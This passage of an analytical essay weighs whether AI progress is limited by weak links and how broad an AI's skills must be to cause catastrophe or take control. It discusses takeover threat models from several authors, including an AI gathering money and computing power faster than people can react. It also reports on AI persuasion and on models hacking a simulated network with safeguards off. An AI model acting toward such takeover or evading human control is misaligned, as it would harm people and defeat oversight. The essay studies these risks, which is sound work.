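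These are weak links for the economy as a whole, and a particular project may have different ones. An AI company needs chips, electricity and experiments to train a better model, but it doesn't need to run a kindergarten, so research could accelerate for some time while the wider economy barely changed. A job can also have weak links that remain after AI improves at one of its tasks. Jones recalls Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

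### If intelligence is no longer the bottleneck

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang argued that intelligence is no longer what keeps AI from surpassing people in every field. He said the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He takes this as a reason to expect AI to overtake people almost everywhere. In a weak-link model, though, those gaps determine the result, however strong everything else is.

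The gaps he names also differ greatly. A company can collect know-how from experts, and "plumbing", such as connecting a model to the right databases, is ordinary engineering. Experiments take as long as the process being studied, unless researchers can find a faster substitute.

Wang also reasons that AI research is less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be able to automate all of it. He treats difficulty as a single scale. A program could check every line of Claude's proof, whereas the agents in the open-ended research test had to recognise for themselves when an approach was failing, and they mostly didn't. A better argument for his conclusion is that many AI experiments take hours or days, so AI researchers get answers much faster than medical researchers do.

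Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, doubts that a shortage of intelligence is the main obstacle to curing cancer. She emphasises the complexity of the disease, the lack of good patient data and the slow testing of treatments. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and six to test. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six, making the process about 1.7 times as fast. More intelligence in the design stage could not shorten it further.

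In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns and asks how much additional intelligence helps when other factors limit progress. These include the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems that nobody can predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

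A tenfold speed-up requires AI to remove nine-tenths of the time that research takes, including most of the waiting. Amodei argues that intelligence can find ways around many of the limits, given time. Clinical trials, for instance, are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked twice as well would need about a quarter as many. That would speed up recruitment, but doctors would still have to wait years to learn whether patients lived longer.

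## How broad would a system have to be to cause a catastrophe?

The step from "AI matches all the experts" to "AI could overpower humanity" depends on whether causing a catastrophe is more like developing a medicine or sabotaging one. A medicine has to pass every stage of testing before it helps anyone, but a saboteur could stop it by ruining one stage. If causing a catastrophe is like sabotage, one skill may be enough, and the argument doesn't need the claim that AI could match whole professions.

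### Taking control and doing damage

Taking and keeping control of the world would probably require many abilities at once. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman suggest that an AI might have to set up companies to raise money, win political campaigns in several countries and secretly build laboratories. To keep running afterwards, it would also need a supply of electricity and chips.

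Suppose that taking control requires six abilities, and that an AI has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. (These figures, like the other probabilities in this section, are invented.) Its overall chance is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If one of the six chances is only 10%, the overall chance falls to 6%. Lowering all six from 90% to 80% would only reduce the overall chance to 26%, so one serious weakness protects people better than six modest ones. This protection may not last, because the AI could pay people to do what it does badly, or trick them into doing it, and its developer has most reason to improve its weakest ability.

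Causing damage can be a disjunctive task, in Steiner's sense, because one success may be enough. If an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any one organisation and tries 500 of them, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The attacker has to keep trying but doesn't need to know any economics. Whether a break-in leads to a catastrophe depends on how much else relies on the systems it damages.

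Jones's weak-link model implies that the benefits of AI will arrive slowly, but he argues that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. His example is somebody using an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The effect is lopsided, as the formula behind his estimate for unlimited software shows. If σ is ½ and software accounts for 2% of costs, output as a share of its normal level is 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02/*x*), where *x* is the amount of working software relative to today.

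| Working software, relative to today | Output, relative to today |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 102% |
| Half | 98% |
| A tenth | 85% |
| A hundredth | 34% |
| None | 0% |

The last rows exaggerate the danger, because people improvise. In November 2026 an attack disrupted some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, but benefit and pension payments continued as normal, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Damage also has to last to be catastrophic. A country that lost half its output for a week would lose about 1% of its output for the year.

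If Jones is right, the dangers could also arrive well before most of the benefits. We might see serious AI-enabled failures in banking or power supply while economic growth is still ordinary. If attacks by increasingly skilled AIs kept causing only short interruptions, that would suggest important systems have more backups than his chain allows for.

People who want to do harm can also supply the breadth of skills themselves. Suppose a plot has five stages, and a group has a 90% chance of managing each of the first four but only a 5% chance at the fifth, so its overall chance is about 3%. An AI that raises the fifth to 90%, and is useless at everything else, raises the overall chance to 59%. If the group had two such weak stages, though, fixing one would bring its overall chance to only 3%. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, MI6, warned in December of "potentially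 catastrophic risks" from rogue actors who might use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The danger of such a group having an AI depends more on what the group lacks than on how many professions the AI has mastered.

### How many advantages are enough?

Even taking control may not require an AI to be better than humans at everything. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith points out that humans conquered the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees and being worse than rabbits at telling sounds apart. He bets that today's AI could defeat humanity if it also had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and AI production automated from end to end. If he is wrong now, he doubts he will still be wrong in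 three or four years. He therefore suggests that people who don't want to hand over control should think about restricting at least one of the three.

This list also requires every item, but it contains no professions, and robots and production lines are not mental skills. If Smith is right, the number of robots and automated chip factories is a better warning sign than the number of fields in which AI beats the experts. The comparison with animals does show that a species can dominate without winning at every task, but it is less helpful for identifying which advantages are decisive. It also leaves out that people could have obedient AI systems advising them, whereas animals had no such help from humans. It would count against Smith if AI systems with long memories and real autonomy kept losing to people in contests over money or computing power, even when they had robots.

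At a conference in October 2026, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, singled out persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as particularly important skills for an AI that might not reliably follow human intentions, NDTV reports. An AI could have all three and still be bad at chemistry. Turner expects strategic thinking to improve as people give AI systems jobs like running a company. If all three skills are necessary, the danger depends mostly on the weakest of them, and progress in mathematics is little evidence of that danger. The list would be incomplete if a system with all three skills still achieved little without engineers or robots.

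Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system that could cause a catastrophe to have a general advantage rather than a particular set of skills. They use "superintelligence" for a system so far ahead that no individual or real group of people could compete with it in any domain of practical importance (*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, If Anyone Builds It, 2025). Such a system could overpower humanity almost by definition, but the definition is not evidence that anyone will build one.

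Their argument doesn't depend on the definition, however. They call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction, and in the takeover scenario in their book the AIs start out only slightly smarter than people. The argument rests on whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities. They think AI will probably acquire it in full and then surpass people. A few remaining weaknesses in the AI would then offer little protection, because a better general problem-solver could look for ways around them.

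If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI that surpasses people should also do well in unfamiliar fields, including those with little feedback. Their view would lose support if systems kept getting much better at problems with checkable answers but stayed mediocre at judging which problems matter. The evidence from physics looks more like this second pattern so far, but it comes from systems that they might not consider smarter than people overall.

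### Persuasion and hacking today

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems are already more persuasive in text conversations than skilled people, including championship debaters and professional fundraisers. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. Most of the effect faded within months. An AI also has to get people to talk to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is.

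In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. No security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

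Models are therefore strong in two of Turner's three skills, at least in tests. Their strategic thinking is the most uncertain, and the war games did little to settle how good it is. If causing a catastrophe requires all three skills, models' poor strategic thinking may currently be preventing one.

Hacking ability alone may be enough for a system to do damage without taking control. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity through that ability alone, for instance by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Attackers may not need that much skill. IBTimes UK reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the tools did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't do. But they were faster,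 more persistent and cheaper, so their advantage came from volume rather than a wider range of skills.

That evidence supports the idea that one skill can do harm. It is much weaker evidence that one skill can cause a catastrophe, because the harm so far has mostly been disruption that organisations can repair. But more people may gain access to the skill. The AI Security Institute thinks open-weight models may reach comparable hacking ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. People can run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them.

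### How far ahead can anyone plan?

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI will far outperform all of today's humans in many fields. They still doubt that it would take over, because its rivals would be people with powerful AI tools. Those tools would need only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and people could judge the results on their merits. To take over, an AI with long-term goals would have to be much more powerful than people using such tools. Its advantage would have to come from long-term planning, where Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence helps least.

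They compare this with weather forecasting. Sophisticated models beat simple rules by a wide margin a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts because small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Someone who measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately can forecast about 20 days further ahead, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring it a million times more accurately adds only about 40 days. If politics and business are similarly unpredictable, a vastly better mind may not be able to predict much further ahead than a good human one.

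Barak and Edelman also cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance exams. The heads of large companies averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2, compared with 7.4 for doctors and 7 for economists. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers if the ability to process information were the key to leadership. I find this less convincing than the weather example, because nobody in the Swedish data thinks a thousand times faster than anyone else, and boards and voters also choose leaders for their connections and charm.

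They also argue that it is hard to train a system for long tasks. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system gets through 100 actions 37% of the time but through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that has to learn from the final result would therefore see very few successes on long tasks. Developers can partly get around this by rewarding progress along the way, but only if somebody knows what progress looks like.

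Barak and Edelman predict that AI engineers may well dominate human engineers without AI tools, while an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one. They imagine firms run entirely by AI competing with firms that have a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. If the all-AI firms consistently won over several years, that would be strong evidence against their prediction. The models that ran the simulated vending machine fell far short of a good strategy, but the test covered only one small business, and the models are now old.

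Barak and Edelman's argument has a gap, because an AI might not need to plan years ahead. A captain who gets a new weather forecast every hour can manage without a monthly one. Similarly, an AI could keep gathering money and computing power and react to each event faster than people do. Smith also thinks AI may never get much better than people at judgement and intuition, but he expects speed and memory to matter more. Barak and Edelman's essay also predates agents that can finish a week's work, although a week is far shorter than the plans it discusses. They deliberately leave aside people who use AI for warfare or other harm, so they are not answering Jones.

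### Defenders have AI too

A more direct reply to Jones is that defenders of a weak link can use the same technology as its attackers. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people build far more software with mathematical proofs of its security. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, recommends checking code with AI before using it. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an official at the UK's NCSC says the government is already finding flaws that would have taken weeks or months to find.

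Suppose a system has 200 flaws and an attacker's AI can find 50 of them. If the owner runs an equally good AI first and fixes everything it finds, the attacker may find nothing, even though 150 flaws remain. Defenders only need to fix the flaws an attacker could find before the attacker finds them, which gives an advantage to whoever uses a new model first.

Fixing vulnerabilities is often the slow part. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it, and some old equipment can't be updated at all. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses. After the AI Security Institute's test, the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. He added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according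 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

If defence benefits more than attack, serious break-ins should become rarer among organisations that adopt the new tools, even as the models improve. The rise in attacks since September suggests the opposite, but it covers only a few months, and a count of reported incidents leaves out the attacks that defenders prevented. A persistent rise among organisations that had patched quickly and used the best tools would be much stronger evidence that attackers have the advantage.

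Success in cybersecurity might not carry over to other dangers. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine still has to go through trials, factories and clinics.
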